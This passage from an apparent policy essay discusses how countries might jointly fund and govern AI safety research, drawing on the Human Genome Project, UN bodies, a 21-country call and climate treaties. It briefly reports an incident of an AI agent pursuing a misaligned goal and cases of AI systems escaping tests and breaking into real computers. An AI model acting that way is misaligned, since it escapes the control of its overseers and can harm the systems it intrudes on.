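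The Project might also draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can see how developers build a system and object to mistakes before release. Suppose it hires 100 people, 60 from companies' safety teams and 40 from other fields. If the companies replace nobody, the world gains 40 safety researchers. If they replace half of those who leave with people new to safety, it gains 70. Either way, the Project would add fewer safety researchers than it hires, although the 60 could now publish work that their former employers might have kept secret.

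Ho and colleagues propose letting company researchers hold joint appointments or advisory roles. That would keep some expertise inside the companies, but it would also create conflicts of interest when the Project tested an employer's model. Recruiting mainly from mathematics, computer security and other neighbouring fields would avoid both the loss of company expertise and the conflicts of interest, but the Project would start more slowly.

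The paper leaves open whether a joint laboratory is the best way to do safety research. If governments build one, it should contain several teams with different approaches and fund teams elsewhere.

### How the Human Genome Project worked

Coral argues in *We Need a Human Genome Project for Artificial Intelligence* that the genome project is a better guide to AI than comparisons with nuclear weapons. The project ran from 1990 to 2003 and cost about $2.7 billion in 1991 prices. Twenty centres in Britain, China, France, Germany, Japan and the United States determined the order of the roughly three billion chemical letters in human DNA.

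The Human Genome Project succeeded partly because the task was easy to define and divide. Everyone could tell how much remained to be done, and each centre could take a different stretch of DNA, which made the sequence a summation good. China joined in 1999 and contributed about 1%. Governments and charities mostly paid for centres in their own countries, so the project needed no treaty and no large common budget.

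The Human Genome Project's leaders agreed early on, at a 1996 meeting in Bermuda, that centres should release new sequences to the public, preferably within 24 hours. This prevented any centre from collecting other centres' data while withholding its own.

The rule couldn't stop outsiders from free-riding. Celera, an American company founded in 1998, combined the public data with its own and charged customers for access to its database. The public project responded by working faster, and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, increased its funding. In this case, competition from a free-rider helped produce more of the public good.

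Much of AI safety research differs from the genome project. Nobody can say what fraction of the alignment problem remains, and some findings would be dangerous to publish within 24 hours. Genome researchers could also obtain DNA from volunteers without a company's permission, which safety researchers often need to study AI systems. The genome project is therefore a better model for work that countries can divide and publish, such as tests in many languages or a shared archive of AI incidents, than for finding a new alignment method.

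### The UN's panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies, a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI and a Global Dialogue in which governments can discuss it. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members, who serve as individuals. They produce annual reports on non-military AI and shorter briefs on urgent topics. They are supposed to inform policy without prescribing it, and the UN does not review or approve their findings.

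Government representatives approve the key documents of the UN's climate panel line by line. The AI panel does not need this approval, so it can write faster and more bluntly, but a government can more easily dismiss a finding it never approved.

The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. It covers seven areas, including AI science, the economy, security, human rights and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

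The first brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covered the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident and appeared about two months after it. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief's main conclusion that the incident combined a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. Stopping the incident, it adds, gives no assurance that people can reliably control AI agents. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security as well as corporate governance.

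The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6–7 July. The EU's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) describes it as the first meeting of all UN members dedicated to governing AI. IISD, a policy institute that reports on UN meetings, listed the Secretary-General's four priorities as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. The next session is due in New York in May 2027, according to Fudan University.

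Neither body has a mandate to fund research, but credible evidence could still lead governments that underestimate the danger to spend more. It is too early to say whether the panel has changed any government's budget.

### China's proposed organisation

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and China offered to host it in that city. The proposal emphasised wider access to AI and help for developing countries, along with common rules, so it is more about making AI itself a global public good than about paying for safety research.

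Such an organisation could still do useful safety work, for instance by training testers in the many countries outside the network of institutes. But it and Western-led bodies might develop separate standards, so that the same model passes under one set and fails under the other. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) makes a single global organisation look unlikely for now. The two sides could at least publish their test methods and use the same definition of a serious incident.

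### The call by 21 countries

On 22 September 2026 the Dutch government published a joint call by leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, headed the list. Other signatories included Germany's chancellor and the prime ministers of Australia, Canada, the Netherlands, Singapore and Spain. As Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports, they made three requests:

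1. Companies should test frontier models before release and give qualified outsiders enough access to assess the risks. The tests should be mandatory.
2. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluations.
3. UN members should consider a new body to set standards, check compliance and call countries together when AI passes agreed levels of capability.

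The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Most of the leading developers are based in the United States and China, so the signatories cannot make those companies test their models at home. The signatories could bar untested models from their own markets, as countries do with uncertified aircraft. The European Union's market is large enough for that threat to matter, but the threat would have little effect on a system that a company uses only internally.

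*The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) describes the leaders behind this effort as a club of Western presidents and prime ministers. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a "technology stability" body to help set norms. France later issued a separate declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which describes building safe and widely available AI as a common responsibility.

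Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argued in March that rapid progress towards global governance might become possible only in a crisis. The September call gives this some support, since it cites recent cases of AI systems escaping tests and breaking into real computers. But those incidents were not enough to bring in the two countries that matter most.

### Who answers for the risk?

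Blomquist and colleagues' worry about diluted responsibility is also about fairness. The UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, quoted Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN panel, as saying that "concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests" largely determine the speed and direction of AI. It would be unfair for taxpayers in Kenya or Estonia to pay to make AI companies' products safe while the companies kept the profits.

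Developers should still pay for testing their own products, while the common fund should pay for new methods. The fund can help by publishing who paid for what, and by supporting work on a company's model only if the company lets outsiders test it.

This answer depends on the developer's home government. If that government demands no tests, the fund may pay for them because otherwise there would be none. The objection is therefore a strong reason to regulate developers, but stopping shared research would leave the countries exposed to the danger even worse off.

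### Common but differentiated responsibilities

Climate agreements have dealt with similar complaints through the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", adopted at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992. Under it, every country has a duty to protect the environment, but those that have done more damage and are richer should do more. For AI, the countries that host frontier developers would pay the largest shares and face the strictest duties. A country with no AI industry might only have to report incidents and secure its own systems.

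The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries about ten extra years to give up the chemicals it banned, and richer countries financed a fund to cover the additional costs. An AI agreement could similarly give poorer countries later deadlines and pay for their testers.

The Kyoto Protocol set binding emissions limits only for a fixed list of richer countries, which left out China, soon to become the world's largest emitter. The United States cited the exemption of developing countries as one reason for staying out. A list based on national income would have the same fault for AI, because China calls itself a developing country and its companies train some of the world's best models. It would be better to attach the strictest duties to an activity, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. This would exempt nearly all poor countries but still cover China.

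Some governments fear that safety demands will slow their development. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, told UN News (2026) that "AI will not close divides by itself", because the benefits go to places that already have institutions, skills and data. If so, delaying a frontier model by a few months would probably do little to slow development in a country that lacks all three. The fear is more justified for open-weight models, which people can adapt to local needs without paying the developer. A ban on releasing them would hurt poorer countries most, so those countries have much to gain from research that makes these models safer to release.

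Safety research can also make AI more useful to them. In the network's second joint test, for example, models answering in Kiswahili sometimes included a disclaimer and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. A developer that tested only in English could easily miss this fault.

### What a real say requires

Rich countries may also write the rules. Adan and colleagues distinguish authority over what to test from authority over the computers, models and money that the test needs. Kenya, the network's only African member, gained some authority over what to test when it wrote fraud tasks for the third joint test. But Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the scoring system, and there is no record of Kenya running a model in any of the three tests.

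Who gets a say matters for accuracy as well as fairness. In the third test, the automatic judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India is not a member of the network, and the Kenyan staff who could best spot mistakes in Kiswahili had little control over the judging system.

National wealth does not fully explain who runs the tests, since there is no record of Canada running a model either. Published reports also can't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role. Adan and colleagues found a similar pattern in 12 African projects, where teams that designed a test but did not control its resources were at most partly independent. This is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence.

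Their recommendations give a funder a practical standard. A country has a real say if its researchers:

- have direct access to the models and can repeat a test themselves
- lead at least one part of the work
- choose their own methods and can publish what they find
- have computing power and money that will last for several years.

The equipment need not cost much. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used about 20 hours on high-end processors for one study. Permanent staff cost more. As an illustration, if a ten-person team and its computing cost $2 million a year, ten teams would cost $20 million, just over 1% of the lowest estimate of world spending on AI safety in 2026.

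Countries also need influence over which topics receive money. Giving each country one vote would let a majority spend money that it hadn't contributed, while allocating votes in proportion to payments would leave poor countries with almost no votes. The Global Environment Facility, which funds environmental projects in developing countries, addresses both problems. If its council cannot reach a consensus, a decision needs the support of 60% of the participating countries and of donors who gave 60% of the money.

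A vote does little for a government that has nobody to read the proposals, and a seat on the committee comes too late if other countries have already chosen the topics. The fund should therefore pay for scientific advisers in poorer member countries and invite those countries to suggest topics before it drafts the first list. The network could start sooner by asking Kenya to lead the fraud tests in its next joint exercise, including running the models and publishing the results.
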